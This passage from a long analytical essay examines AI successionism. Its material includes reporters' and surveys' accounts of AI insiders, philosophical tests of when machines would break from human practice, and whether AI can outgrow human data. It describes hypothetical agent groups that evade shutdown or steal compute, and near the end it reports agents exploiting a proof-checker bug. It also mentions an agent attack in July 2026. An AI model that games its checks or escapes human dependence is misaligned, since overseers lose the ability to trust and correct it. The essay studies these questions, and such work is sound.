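Views differ within each profession. Among AI researchers, Sutton welcomes a successor to humanity, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of slow adoption. Many safety researchers think a superintelligence could displace people, and they work to prevent that, but some would hand control to an AI they trusted. Social scientists such as Farrell tend to compare AI with markets and bureaucracies, and philosophers have argued both for and against replacing humanity. The dispute also doesn't divide industry from its critics, since Agüera y Arcas at Google and Weyl at Microsoft both expect people to remain part of any superintelligence.

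People also change sides. In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that his first allegiance was to the Singularity, not humanity. Arc quotes him as adding, "If it comes down to Us or Them, I'm with Them." In 2000 he founded an institute to bring about the Singularity, which he later decided would probably kill everyone.

### What reporters heard in San Francisco

The writer Jasmine Sun has interviewed researchers at the leading AI companies off the record, for an hour at a time, about what they expect. In *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe* (2026), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in June, she said that almost none of them knew what advice to give an ordinary 17-year-old. When she asked why they were building the technology anyway, many said it would end disease and poverty if it went well. Others said somebody else would build it if they didn't, and some wanted a financial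 stake in the result.

A smaller group held what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. At a conference workshop, one man told her he was less worried about what would happen to humans than about "the monkeys" still being in charge. Another said he was more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to people next year. Sun considers such views niche and doesn't think most people in the companies share them.

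Her interviewer suspected that much of this was posturing. Sun agreed that some of it was, but said that jokes can reveal what people feel unable to say, and that some people act on them. Her example was the "permanent underclass", a half-serious name for everyone who owns no part of an AI company when human labour loses its value. A friend told her that about half of her doctoral cohort at Berkeley had decided to finish early and join AI companies. This is some evidence that a joke can affect careers, but that joke was about money, so it doesn't show that anyone takes a job in order to replace humanity.

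Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (November 2026) describes what she heard in her first three weeks in San Francisco. An employee of a big AI company told her that an AI would end up permanently ruling humanity, and he hoped it would be a kind one. He did not prefer this outcome, but he could see no other, and he thought it much better than everybody dying. Teslo found that many people consider such a handover one of the better possibilities. Successionism seemed rare to her, though she had overheard people say it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better replaced them. She quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis, who wrote that "man evolved to mine the silicon".

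Sun and Teslo agree that few people want humanity replaced, but they were moving in the same city and perhaps in the same circles. Their reports are good evidence that the belief exists among people with influence, who might not have admitted to it on the record. They cannot show how common it is. Suppose only 2 per cent of people in AI held it, and a reporter talked to 100 of them at random. The chance of meeting at least one would be

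1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

Reporters also meet a skewed sample of people, because they go where the talk is interesting. They remember the man who called humans monkeys better than the people who wanted to cure cancer.

A survey avoids this problem by asking everyone on a list the same question. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38 and 51 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on the question's wording. This fits Teslo's impression that many people in San Francisco put the risk at 10 per cent or more. But the question was about what researchers expected, so someone who would welcome a successor could give the same answer as someone who dreads one.

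The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, says that few people think humans should get out of AI's way, but that those who do hold positions of great influence. Sutton is one influential person who has spoken openly. In an article excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he compared AI to a child and asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did wrong. When the reporter asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he replied that he didn't think there was "anything sacred about human DNA".

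Sun's best example of one person's belief making a difference is the early history of DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Hardly any investor would fund a company that wanted to build superintelligence and had no product. Luke Nosek, of the investment firm Founders Fund, thought the goal was possible and backed the company. His belief made a difference because almost nobody else shared it. But several rich companies now compete to build superintelligence, and a researcher who hopes for a successor to humanity does much the same work there as one who hopes to cure cancer. The belief that somebody will build it anyway is far more common, and probably does more to keep people working on it.

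### What podcast guests argued

In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) studied 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, with 408 different speakers. Their counts are easier to interpret because this body of material is fixed. They treated each opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises. Two language models separately read summaries of what a speaker had said and listed each conclusion, the premises the speaker gave for it, and any unstated premises it needed. A third model reconciled the two lists. The models labelled each premise as a fact, a forecast, a cause, a definition or a value judgment. This produced 1,719 chains about AI, and 1,130 conclusions about its risks and effects.

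The models then paired optimists with pessimists and looked for the earliest premise on which each pair conflicted. In one pair, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, said that developers can control how an AI behaves through its design, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies AI safety, said that controlling a superintelligence is impossible. The models traced the rest of their disagreement to that point. The 26 optimistic and 43 pessimistic conclusions about extinction risk formed 1,118 pairs, and the models classified 1,072 of them as real disagreements. Truong and colleagues concluded that the two camps have much the same values but differ over whether designers can foresee what a very complex system will do.

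That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because speakers left more than 90 per cent of the moral premises unstated and the models filled them in. Yampolskiy's chain, for instance, includes the unstated premise that the destruction of humanity is bad. He no doubt believes this, but some successionists reject it. A method that fills in unstated premises with the usual opinion will tend to find that people share that opinion.

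In September 2026 Truong and colleagues published a larger analysis, which sorted arguments about extinction by the question they answered. Twenty optimistic chains of argument and 16 pessimistic ones addressed whether advanced AI would be humanity's protector or its successor. The most common pessimistic argument, made by six speakers, was that AI will make humans obsolete and take over their dominant role on Earth. The most common optimistic argument, made by five, was that AI will save people from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases.

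Values do seem to divide people in some of the other arguments. Four speakers on the optimistic side and two on the pessimistic side pointed out that machines can hibernate and repair themselves. The four concluded that machines could carry life and a human legacy to other planets even if biological humans died out, while the two concluded that the future belongs to machines. These forecasts are almost the same, and the speakers differ mainly in whether they are glad about them. Elsewhere in the catalogue, one speaker argues that extinction by AI would be less bad than extinction by disease, because the universe could go on doing something interesting.

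The models seem to have extracted the arguments accurately. Two human reviewers checked 200 chains and accepted 196 without reservation. The choice of speakers is the bigger limitation. One host invited them all, about 88 per cent were men, and academics and technology executives made up more than 60 per cent of those who discussed AI risk. The six guests who expect a successor illustrate the argument well enough, but they are weak evidence of how many people accept it.

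### Relief from an uncomfortable thought

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit asks why successionism might spread, leaving aside whether it is true. Most people who work on advanced AI have heard the argument that humans would struggle to control minds much more powerful than their own. This is hard to reconcile with helping to build such minds and wanting to think of themselves as good. Kulveit also points to the sadness of becoming obsolete, the dread of extinction, the wish to be on the winning side, and a centuries-old habit of expecting technology to make life better.

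The discomfort goes away if a person can believe that the future will be good, that history is heading there, and that people who build AI are its heroes. Kulveit thinks such stories arise by trial and error, without anyone having to plan them. People keep recombining old ideas, and most of the combinations don't spread, but a few relieve the discomfort, so others repeat them. The old ideas include the beliefs that humans are cruel, that progress can't be stopped, that prejudice against other kinds of mind is wrong, and that AIs are our children.

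AI systems may help spread the idea of AI succeeding humanity. A chatbot that claims to be conscious and bonds with its user may persuade that user to protect it and publicise its ideas, so such personas tend to spread. Companies work against this because they want their products to seem harmless. Kulveit expects the result to be a mild version of the idea, with talk of partnership and cosmic evolution, but says the overall effect is unclear.

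This account plausibly explains why people close to AI need some story, but it explains less well why they would choose successionism. Kulveit mentions other stories that would bring the same relief, such as "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI at about the human level), and calls successionism a less common result. Most of the researchers Sun interviewed had settled on one of the others. The discomfort also can't explain where the idea came from. In 1988, when few people had any reason to worry about machines succeeding humanity, Moravec was already looking forward to it.

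If the account is right, the pressure should be greatest among people closest to AI development. A survey could test this by comparing engineers at AI companies with programmers elsewhere. In the larger podcast analysis, speakers from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic. This fits the account, but it could also be because people who fear AI avoid working on it, or because people in industry know something others don't.

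One reader objected that nearly the same essay could be written about AI safety, and that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them. Kulveit conceded part of this, and had notes for a similar piece about the belief in doom. He also remarked that explaining how an ideology spreads tends to weaken almost any ideology. If so, the weakening is not evidence that the ideology is false, since a true one would weaken too.

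### Novels and nuclear strategy

In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes how people argue about AI. The dream comes from Vinge, who offered two endings, one in which machines casually eliminate humanity and another in which people become like gods with superhuman servants. In *Vico's Singularity*, Farrell calls this choice "Vinge's Fork" and places on it both the people in Silicon Valley who fear AI and those who celebrate it. On this account, both groups took their shared picture of AI from Vinge.

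James O'Sullivan, a lecturer in digital humanities at University College Cork, traces the idea further back, to the 1950s and the RAND Corporation, a think tank where strategists worked out how a nuclear war might go. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, he argues that people at RAND learned to think of intelligence as pure calculation, with no connection to culture or politics, and that the founders of AI adopted this way of thinking.

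The earlier date is more accurate. Butler wrote about mechanical successors in 1863 and Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, so Vinge may have popularised the picture but did not invent it. The Cold War story also applies to the rival view, so if military money discredits the idea of a successor, it discredits the idea of a partnership as well. Allen Newell was on RAND's staff and Herbert Simon was a consultant there when they wrote the program that Simon's family acted out with index cards, which is one of Shalizi's own examples. Engelbart wrote his plan for augmenting human intellect under a contract with the US Air Force.

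O'Sullivan has a better argument, which doesn't depend on the history. He says that the people who predict superintelligence most loudly are the ones building it, and that once everyone accepts it as inevitable, nobody asks whether it should exist, and a few technologists decide for the rest. Sun's interviews partly support him, since many of the researchers told her that somebody was bound to build it. Yudkowsky and Soares are exceptions, because they aren't building it and want a ban.

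### What each side gains

Podcast guests also explain away each other's beliefs. In Truong and colleagues' catalogue, one guest attributes the fear of AI to clever men worrying about losing their status, and two blame a century of stories about robots. On the other side, six guests describe complacency and denial, including among researchers who find the risks too unsettling to face.

Each view makes some group look important. If AI is the next stage of cosmic evolution, an engineer who improves a chatbot is contributing to one of the great events in the history of the universe. People who study how to prevent AI from killing everyone have the most important job in the world if that danger is imminent. Talk of the danger also helps AI companies, because a product that could end civilisation must be powerful. Sun says they used such talk for years to attract staff and investors, though it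 now makes the public distrust them. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that philosophers might judge whether AIs are fit to take over, which would give philosophers an important role too.

The critics also have something to gain. If AI is a social technology, the world needs social scientists to explain it, and Farrell and Shalizi say openly that their disciplines should help to map what is happening. If superintelligence is a story told by the powerful, the world needs people trained to interpret stories, such as a lecturer in digital humanities, to see through it. Farrell admits in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that the social sciences are nowhere near ready for the job, which someone seeking only status would not say. But Yudkowsky also lost something by changing his mind, because he had to give up the project he had founded an institute to pursue.

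Motives like these affect how much anyone should learn from a person's say-so. Suppose a listener gives some claim an even chance of being true. One speaker would assert it 90 per cent of the time if it were true and 80 per cent of the time if it were false, because asserting it is good for business. Hearing that speaker should raise the listener's estimate only to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 0.53

Testimony from a speaker with less at stake, who would assert the claim only 30 per cent of the time if it were false, should raise the estimate to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75. The first speaker's motive makes their testimony nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not lower the estimate below one half.

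Ideas from fiction sometimes turn out to be right. The physicist Leo Szilard read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs, *The World Set Free*, in 1932, and the next year he worked out how a nuclear chain reaction might release atomic energy. Anyone who had dismissed the bomb because it came from a novel would have been wrong. The origin of a belief matters more when the person who holds it has no other reason for it. Someone who expects a computer to wake up only because it happens in books should drop the belief on noticing this. I. J. Good did give a reason for expecting an intelligence explosion. Finding out whether he was right requires checking whether each improvement in AI makes the next one easier or harder to find, which the history of RAND can't show.

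## What would count as a break with human practice

Suppose I. J. Good was right, and machines kept designing better machines until people were far behind. The machines might have broken with human practice, or they might be carrying it further. The philosopher David Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, would decide which by asking whether the machines still needed people. Another philosopher, Reza Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part II*, would ask whether they gave reasons and took responsibility for them. The two could reach opposite conclusions about the same machine.

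### Leaving the human network

People have always depended on culture as well as biology. To do long division, people must learn a routine and a number system that others invented, and dairy farming seems to have favoured genes that let adults digest milk. Roden therefore treats people, languages, tools, laws and cities as parts of one system, which he calls the Wide Human. An entity belongs to this system as long as it depends on it to keep functioning and contributes something to it, so pets, mobile phones and toothbrushes are "wide humans".

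Next he defines descent broadly enough to cover machines. An entity is a wide human descendant if it results from a technically mediated process that has one of two causes:

- a part of the Wide Human, whether biological, technological or a mixture; or
- something that is already a wide human descendant.

The second clause means that a system designed by a system that people designed still counts, however many generations later. A wide human descendant is posthuman if and only if

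1. it has ceased to belong to the Wide Human as a result of technical alteration; or
2. it is a wide descendant of such a being.

This is the disconnection thesis. Roden (2011) had used the name for a different idea, that humans might be unable to understand posthuman lives or compare their value with that of human lives. In the later version, a posthuman could be easy to understand.

Another approach would be to find something essential to being human, such as reason or moral autonomy, and call any descendant that had lost it posthuman. People could then work out in advance what they stood to lose. But biologists don't need essences to tell species apart. On Ernst Mayr's account, two populations of animals are separate species when they do not interbreed, which can be established without finding a property that every member shares. Roden likewise treats the Wide Human as one very large individual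 with parts, so becoming posthuman means ceasing to be a part. A machine could therefore be posthuman even if it were kind, rational and conscious, and a person who had lost the ability to reason would still be human.

*Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) adds that only agents can disconnect. Otherwise a ruin or a discarded phone would become posthuman as soon as people stopped using it. Roden defines an agent as a system that uses the world around it to maintain itself. This is stricter than the usual meaning in AI, where a program that takes many steps to book a flight counts as an agent even though it does nothing to keep itself going.

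### Three cases

A simple way to apply the definition is to ask how long a system would last if everybody stopped working tomorrow, though this test is not Roden's own.

A firm's trading program would stop if the exchange closed or the electricity failed, probably within days. The program belongs to the Wide Human, even if nobody at the firm can explain its trades. Roden says that financial markets depend on people much as an animal depends on its vital organs. If the firm went bankrupt and left the program running, the program would be like the discarded phone.

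Suppose a group of agents earns money by writing software, uses the money to rent computers, and moves to another supplier whenever one cuts it off. No person sets its goals. The group would be hard to shut down, but it would still need customers, power stations and chip makers, and if people stopped working, it would last about as long as the trading program. It would therefore belong to the Wide Human as much as a self-employed plumber does.

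If the agents steal their computing time, they would depend on the human system but contribute nothing to it, so under a strict reading of the definition they would not belong to it and might count as posthuman. Roden can hardly want that result, because he describes disconnection as gaining the capacity to function and replicate outside the human network, which these agents have not done. Dependence therefore seems to be the part of the definition that matters.

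A line of AI systems that runs its own power and chip plants is a much more serious candidate, but running the plants would not be enough. A chip plant needs very pure chemicals, and machines whose thousands of parts come from hundreds of suppliers. If people still made even one essential part, the line would last only until its stock of that part ran out. If robots could mine, refine, repair and build the next generation of everything, the line would not need people, and every system it then designed would be posthuman under the second condition.

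It is less clear whether the line would have to leave the human system or only be able to. In 2013 Roden wrote of a part of that system becoming capable of an independent career. In 2018 he described a posthuman as something that acts outside the system. A line that could manage alone but kept trading with people would meet the first description and arguably not the second. Its ability to leave would matter more to those people than whether it left, because they could no longer threaten to withhold anything it needed.

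Roden accepts that disconnection might be partial, or so slow that nobody noticed it within a lifetime. He also thinks nobody could know what posthumans would be like until some existed. Since people have a duty to assess what their technology brings about, he concludes that they have an interest in making posthumans or becoming them. The same reasoning would give people an interest in taking any risk that they could assess only by taking it. Roden considers the objection that people should take precautions instead. He replies that a rule against every technology with uncertain long-term effects would forbid nearly all technology, and that precautions should wait for reasonable evidence of harm. This is a fair reply to the strictest kind of precaution, but the clearest evidence that a disconnection was harmful might come too late for people to reverse it.

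### Giving and asking for reasons

For Negarestani, being human means being able to enter the "space of reasons", in which people make claims, defend them and accept what follows from them. In a conversation about his book *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), Negarestani and Mackay discuss the example of calling something blue. Anyone who does this is committed to the thing being coloured and not red, whereas a parrot can say "blue" without being committed to anything. Because such commitments depend on a shared language, intelligence belongs to a community before it belongs to any individual.

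Nothing in this requires a human body. Negarestani says that rational agency need not be biological, and he thinks reasoning can be broken down into simpler abilities that are not themselves reasoning. If so, someone could build a machine that learns to reason step by step. His book follows an imagined child AI called Kanzi as it does this.

Reasoning also changes what people take themselves to be. For centuries many men thought that only men were fit to govern, and they had to give up the idea when they could not defend it. Negarestani thinks this kind of revision has no natural end. He borrows Michel Foucault's image of a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea, and allows that later portraits might share so little with the present one that calling them human would be pointless. But he also writes, in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I* (2014), that the revision preserves "certain invariances",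 which presumably include answering to reasons.

On this view, a general intelligence would both continue and revise the human project. In the conversation, Negarestani says that the human and artificial general intelligence come to have almost the same task, which is to get beyond the forms of experience they happened to start with. He mocks researchers who test for general intelligence by asking for a good cup of coffee, since such an intelligence need not share human tastes.

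The two philosophers would therefore judge the line with its own chip plants very differently. If it argued with mathematicians, admitted its mistakes and accepted what followed from its claims, Negarestani could call it human in the sense he cares about, while Roden would still call it posthuman. If it only gathered energy and copied itself, Roden would consider it just as posthuman, but Negarestani would doubt that it had a mind. Moynihan (2019) stresses in *The Child Is the Parent of the Geist*, a review of the book, that for Negarestani a mind must do more than survive or amass reward. By Negarestani's standard, then, something could displace humanity without being intelligent.

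Roden objects to making agency depend on shared practices. Such a theory needs to explain what turns mere behaviour into a practice, and he thinks the most plausible answer is that a competent interpreter would judge it to be one. But the theory has not explained the interpreter's own mind, so we cannot say it covers every possible mind. He adds that almost no animals would count as agents under the theory. These are good objections to the claim that all agency requires reasons. They are much weaker against a narrower claim that Negarestani could adopt instead, that only something that gives reasons can carry on practices like mathematics.

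### Reasons that people could not follow

If a superintelligence advised a country to abolish its currency for reasons no economist could follow, Roden's definition would not count this as a break, since a system can be baffling and still need people to keep it running. In 2013 Roden also denied that anything could be uninterpretable to humans in principle, because that would require a fixed limit on human understanding, which would amount to a human essence. Posthumans might be too strange for anyone alive to understand, but the technology that produced them might also produce go-betweens who could think in both human and posthuman ways.

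By 2018 Roden was less reassuring. He imagined a "hyperplastic" agent that can change any detail of its own structure. Suppose its beliefs depended on that structure but nobody could work them out by examining the structure, however closely. The agent could then never predict how a change would affect its beliefs, so the concepts of belief and desire would be useless to it. People use those concepts to understand one another, so they might not even recognise it as an agent. Roden presents this agent as an ideal limit that may be impossible to reach. His argument is also open to doubt. The agent could test each change on a copy of itself and watch what the copy did, and "it now believes the bridge is safe" might be a useful summary of the copy's behaviour.

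Roden admits that the example damages his thesis. If people could not recognise an agent, they would have no criteria for telling when one had disconnected. The three cases above are clear only because each involves a system that people could pick out and watch.

Negarestani would probably deny that a reason nobody could assess was a reason. According to Moynihan, he thinks intelligence is necessarily linked to what is intelligible. But he doesn't promise that new reasons will be easy to follow. He says that people have no natural gift for seeing what they are becoming, and that they have to build channels between that and what they think they are. Archimedes could not have followed a modern proof at first sight, but with enough teaching he could have come to understand it. If similar teaching could help economists understand the advice about the currency, that advice would belong to the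 same practice as their own work.

However, the community that assesses the reasons need not include any people. If rational agency need not be biological, machines could question and correct one another in ways no human would ever learn to follow. Negarestani's view seems to allow that this would still be a space of reasons, and even that it would continue the human project. He can therefore accept an outcome in which intelligence carries on human practices without human participants.

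### Is replacement a category error?

Fenoglio (July 2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that machines could not replace human intelligence. He starts from Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that words get their meaning from the activities in which people use them, such as giving orders, joking and explaining. Wittgenstein called these activities language games and held that they make sense only within a form of life, the shared ways of acting and responding that people rarely need to state. This is why he remarked that if a lion could talk, we could not understand it. Even if the lion knew all our words, it would not share our form of life.

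Following a rule also takes more than producing the right output. A calculator gives correct sums, but it does not follow the rule of addition as a child does, because others can correct the child and ask for a justification. Fenoglio finds the same asymmetry in every exchange with a language model. People decide whether an answer is correct, people are accountable for what happens when someone acts on it, and the answer matters only if a person takes it up. Understanding is thus a status within a human practice, and nobody can transfer it to a machine. Saying that AI will replace human intelligence is a category error because it treats this status as a capacity.

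Greater capability would not change this. Fenoglio says openly that no behavioural evidence could show that a machine had the required standing. This makes the argument consistent, but it also means that the argument cannot be used to predict what a very capable machine would do.

Fenoglio and Negarestani both rely on the American philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats meaning as a game of giving and asking for reasons. Negarestani thinks a machine could join the game by building up the necessary abilities, while Fenoglio thinks others would have to grant it a place. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions might grant it one. Weyl and colleagues propose that agents should earn trust through a record of good conduct, and presumably lose it through bad conduct, which looks like a first step toward such institutions.

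The obvious reply is that machines can displace people without understanding them. Fenoglio mentions that cars took over many of the jobs of horses without reproducing a horse's body, and takes this to show that new technology adds to what humans can do without replacing the original. But tractors replaced farm horses without understanding them, and the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 25 million in 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. Fenoglio's argument concerns replacement by the same kind of thing, while people who fear superintelligence mostly worry that machines will take our place, whether or not they are like us.

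Charles Stross's novel *Accelerando*, which Roden discusses, takes the reply to its extreme. Software agents run a system called Economics 2.0, which matches supply with demand too fast for anyone with a continuous personal consciousness to keep up. It grinds up inhabited planets for more productive uses, and nothing in it needs to take part in a human language game. Fenoglio could say that its transactions carry no meaning once no human reads them, but that would not make the people on the planets any safer. Fenoglio accepts that exchanges nobody reads can have effects, and describes the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as unsupervised execution, not autonomy.

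If the argument is right, though, it should trouble people who welcome a successor, because machines could displace humanity without inheriting its practices. Moravec hoped that machines would carry on human culture without human biology. But if correctness depends on people who can challenge and justify what is said, machines that kept printing proofs after the last mathematician had died would not be doing mathematics.

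### Two candidates and one inheritance

An heir continues what came before, and people may disagree about which candidate does. Shkrob's *A Structural Framework for Succession* (2026) gives a mathematical account of how far a description of the candidates can settle such disagreements. It covers any history in which one thing turns into others, such as a company that splits or an AI model that engineers copy and retrain.

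Suppose that one predecessor has two descendants, δ₁ and δ₂. Let S be a rule that says of each whether it inherits, and let σ be a way of swapping the two that leaves everything in the description unchanged. A rule that relies only on the description has to give the same answer after the swap as before it:

S(σ(δ)) = S(δ)

σ turns δ₁ into δ₂, so S(δ₂) = S(δ₁). This means that both descendants inherit, neither does, or the rule leaves both cases undecided. No rule stated in those terms can therefore satisfy a further requirement that exactly one descendant inherit.

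Shkrob illustrates this with school algebra. The expression x² + 1 has no factors among the real numbers, but with complex numbers it splits in two:

x² + 1 = (x − i)(x + i)

Swapping i and −i throughout changes no fact about the real numbers. Nothing in the algebra distinguishes the two, so mathematicians can call one of them "the" square root of −1 only by choosing it.

The same thing can happen with money. Say a company lets an AI agent spend $1 million, and an engineer makes two exact copies and shuts down the original. If the permission passes to whatever has the original's programming and memory, both copies get it, and between them they may try to spend $2 million. The company could let the permission lapse. Shkrob describes three ways to pass it to exactly one copy instead. The company can add a detail to the description of who gets the permission, such as extra training that only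 one copy has had. It can use an outside rule, such as a register that names the copy in charge. Or it can change what there is to decide, for instance by putting forward only one copy. Adding a detail makes a choice possible but doesn't justify it, because someone still has to explain why the extra training should matter.

Shkrob also distinguishes between having a property, being recognised as having it, and being authorised to hold a position because of it. For example, both copies might be equally honest even though only one is authorised to sign cheques.

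The result applies only where a description fits the candidates equally well. AI systems built by rival companies will differ in some details, but people who speak of "our" successor usually describe it briefly, perhaps as something that humans made, that learned from the human record and that surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual work. Two rival superintelligences could fit that description equally well, and it would then give no basis for calling only one of them the heir. A person could accept both, or add a requirement, such as keeping promises to people, and defend it. Sutton's suggestion that people see AIs as offspring is a proposal about whom to recognise, and people could accept any description of where AIs come from and still reject it.

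The word "our" is also a problem, because it is unclear whose heir a language model would be when it learns from millions of people who wanted incompatible things. Shkrob follows the descendants of a single predecessor and leaves aside cases where several lines merge.

A superintelligence could take over even if nobody recognised it as humanity's heir, just as an army that seizes a capital governs it whether or not its general has inherited the crown. It would then be humanity's successor in the sense of holding the leading role.

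### Measuring continuity

In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) proposes five practical tests of whether AI still follows the pattern of earlier technologies. The three lenses are comparisons with nuclear weapons, the Industrial Revolution and the last fifty years of computing. The table pairs each test with the philosophical criterion it comes closest to measuring.

| Test | Sign of continuity | Sign of a break | Nearest criterion |
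|---|---|---|---|
| Forecastability | Simple trends still predict performance | Predictions fail abruptly in many fields | Whether past practice explains what happens |
| Self-improvement loop | People oversee improvements | Systems improve their own training, testing or use without oversight | Roden's independence, in part |
| Governance | Audits and incident reports reduce harm | Harm grows faster than oversight | Whether people can still hold someone to account |
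| Resources | Computing power, energy and data limit AI | Those limits disappear | Roden's dependence, indirectly |
| Absorption | Jobs, schools and laws adapt within years | Change overwhelms them within months | How fast practices can adjust |

The resource test looks closest to Roden's idea, but it measures scarcity rather than dependence. A line of AI systems that had left the human network could still be short of electricity. If people instead built so many power stations that energy stopped limiting AI, the stations would still need human staff. Measuring dependence would require finding out who runs the supply and whether AI could run it instead.

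The self-improvement test measures one part of independence, since a system that could not produce its own successors would need people to produce them. A system could pass the test and still rely on people for chips and repairs. Makrehchi sets no threshold for "materially" improving, which matters because AI already does some AI research work.

Governance is the best measure of whether human practices still constrain what happens. It is also relevant to Fenoglio's argument, although Fenoglio would separate control from accountability. People can lose control of a fast system while a court still holds its owner responsible. A rising count of incidents would show that people were losing control, but not that responsibility had passed to the machine.

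Forecasts are a weaker guide. A trend in test scores could continue smoothly up to the day a system stopped needing people, and Roden thinks nobody could infer the important features of a disconnection beforehand. On Negarestani's view, sudden change is also the wrong thing to look for. He describes reason as a catastrophe whose separate steps have no visible effect, so many reasonable revisions could add up to something unrecognisable without a jump in any test result. The absorption test could also miss a gradual break, because a society might adapt comfortably to having less to do each year.

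In October 2025 Makrehchi found strong signs of continuity but could not rule out a break. Part of the case for continuity was that writing, the printing press, industry and the internet all changed the world, and institutions eventually absorbed them. But all of these technologies needed people to run them. As Roden points out, no earlier revolution in the human system produced a part that could function outside it. The past is therefore good evidence about technologies that stay dependent on people, but little evidence about one that becomes independent.

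None of the five tests measures what Negarestani cares about. To test for that, one could plant an error in the premises a system works from, have a person point it out, and check whether the system gives up every conclusion that relied on it. A system that corrected only the erroneous sentence would be closer to the parrot.

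## Whether AI can outgrow the human record

If AI can only recombine the human record, it has little chance of breaking with human practice, because everything it produces will come from people. A superintelligence of this kind would be a very powerful way of using what people already know. If AI can learn things that the record does not contain, and eventually learn without the record, the case that it would succeed humanity is stronger. That case would still be incomplete, because a machine that could learn without people might still need them to maintain its power supply.

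### Training on its own output

The simplest way for a model to do without human text would be to train on its own writing, but this makes the model worse if nothing else changes.

Suppose that people's heights follow a bell curve. A program measures 100 people, finds the bell curve that makes those measurements most probable (a method called maximum likelihood) and throws the measurements away. It then draws 100 imaginary people from its own curve, fits a new curve to them, and carries on like this. The program takes the average of each sample as the centre of the new curve. That average always sits in the middle of the sample, closer to it than the previous centre was, so the new curve comes out slightly too narrow on average. With n people in each sample, after k rounds

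expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵏ × original variance

where the variance is the average squared distance from the centre. With n = 100, each round loses 1 per cent, and after 100 rounds about 37 per cent is left.

The average drifts too, because each sample's average is slightly off and nothing corrects the error. After 100 rounds it has typically moved by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation. The imaginary people are now too alike and have the wrong average height, and the very tall and very short ones disappeared early on. In a language model, the equivalent losses would be rare words, minority opinions and unusual ways of proving a theorem.

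*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop beyond the human level, cites evidence that language models can also stagnate or degenerate when developers naively train them on their own output. The bell curve example is a worst case, though, because the program discards the real measurements and keeps every sample it generates. A developer can keep the human text and select the best of what the model writes. But that selection requires a way to tell good output from bad that does not just repeat the model's own assessment.

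### What a score adds

Suppose a model's guesses at some quantity form a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an outside check accepts only guesses above 1. About 16 per cent pass, and they average roughly 1.5. If the developer retrains the model on those, its typical guess moves from 0 to 1.5. The model produced every guess, so the new information came from the check. However, the accepted guesses have only about a fifth of the original variance, and the check does not by itself restore variety, so the developer also has to encourage unusual attempts or keep supplying new problems.

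The rules of a game determine who wins, so a program can use them to check its play. DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games of Go, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016 it played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Some commentators took its 37th move in the second game for a mistake, and AlphaGo estimated that a human would play it about once in 10,000 times. AlphaGo won that game. Imitation alone would hardly ever have produced Move 37, but AlphaGo had also learned which moves led to wins.

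In 2017 DeepMind trained a new Go program, AlphaGo Zero, without the human games its earlier version had learned from. It began with random moves and played only against itself. At each turn it searched ahead, which usually turned up a better move than its network's first choice. The developers then trained the network to choose the moves the search had found and to predict the winner. After three days and nearly five million games, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard sequences that people had worked out over centuries, and it later replaced some of them with its own.

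AlphaGo Zero is the clearest case of a system outgrowing the human record, but it outgrew only the record of how to play Go well. People still supplied the rules, including the rule for who wins. Professionals later studied Go programs' moves and played some of them, so the change in Go looks more like a reinterpretation of a human practice than a break from it.

Experiments can test a model's scientific ideas, but they can take months. In mathematics, a program can check a model's proofs. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, has a small core called the kernel, which applies fixed rules of logic to every step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons to trust one computer to check another's work. The kernel is conventional software that has little in common with a language model, and programmers have written versions of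 it in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. A model can therefore use the kernel's checks to learn from its attempts at a theorem that nobody has proved.

The score still has to measure the right thing. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of agents proved mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and the agents learned to exploit the checker rather than learning new mathematics. Some agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop it.

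### Imitation and experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton want to extend this way of learning to everything. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that models are close to exhausting what they can learn from human data. They expect future agents to learn continuously over months or years, to act through computers and laboratory equipment as well as conversation, and to get their rewards from measured results, such as a student's exam marks or a patient's heart rate. Such agents might find better ideas than human raters can recognise, which agents that learn from those raters cannot do.

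Sutton put the point more strongly in his interview with Patel. He described experience as an endless stream of sensation, action and reward, and said that knowledge consists of statements about this stream, which the agent can test as it goes. He argued that text provides no such test, because nothing in it indicates whether a sentence was the right thing to say, and so imitating people gives a machine no real knowledge to build on.

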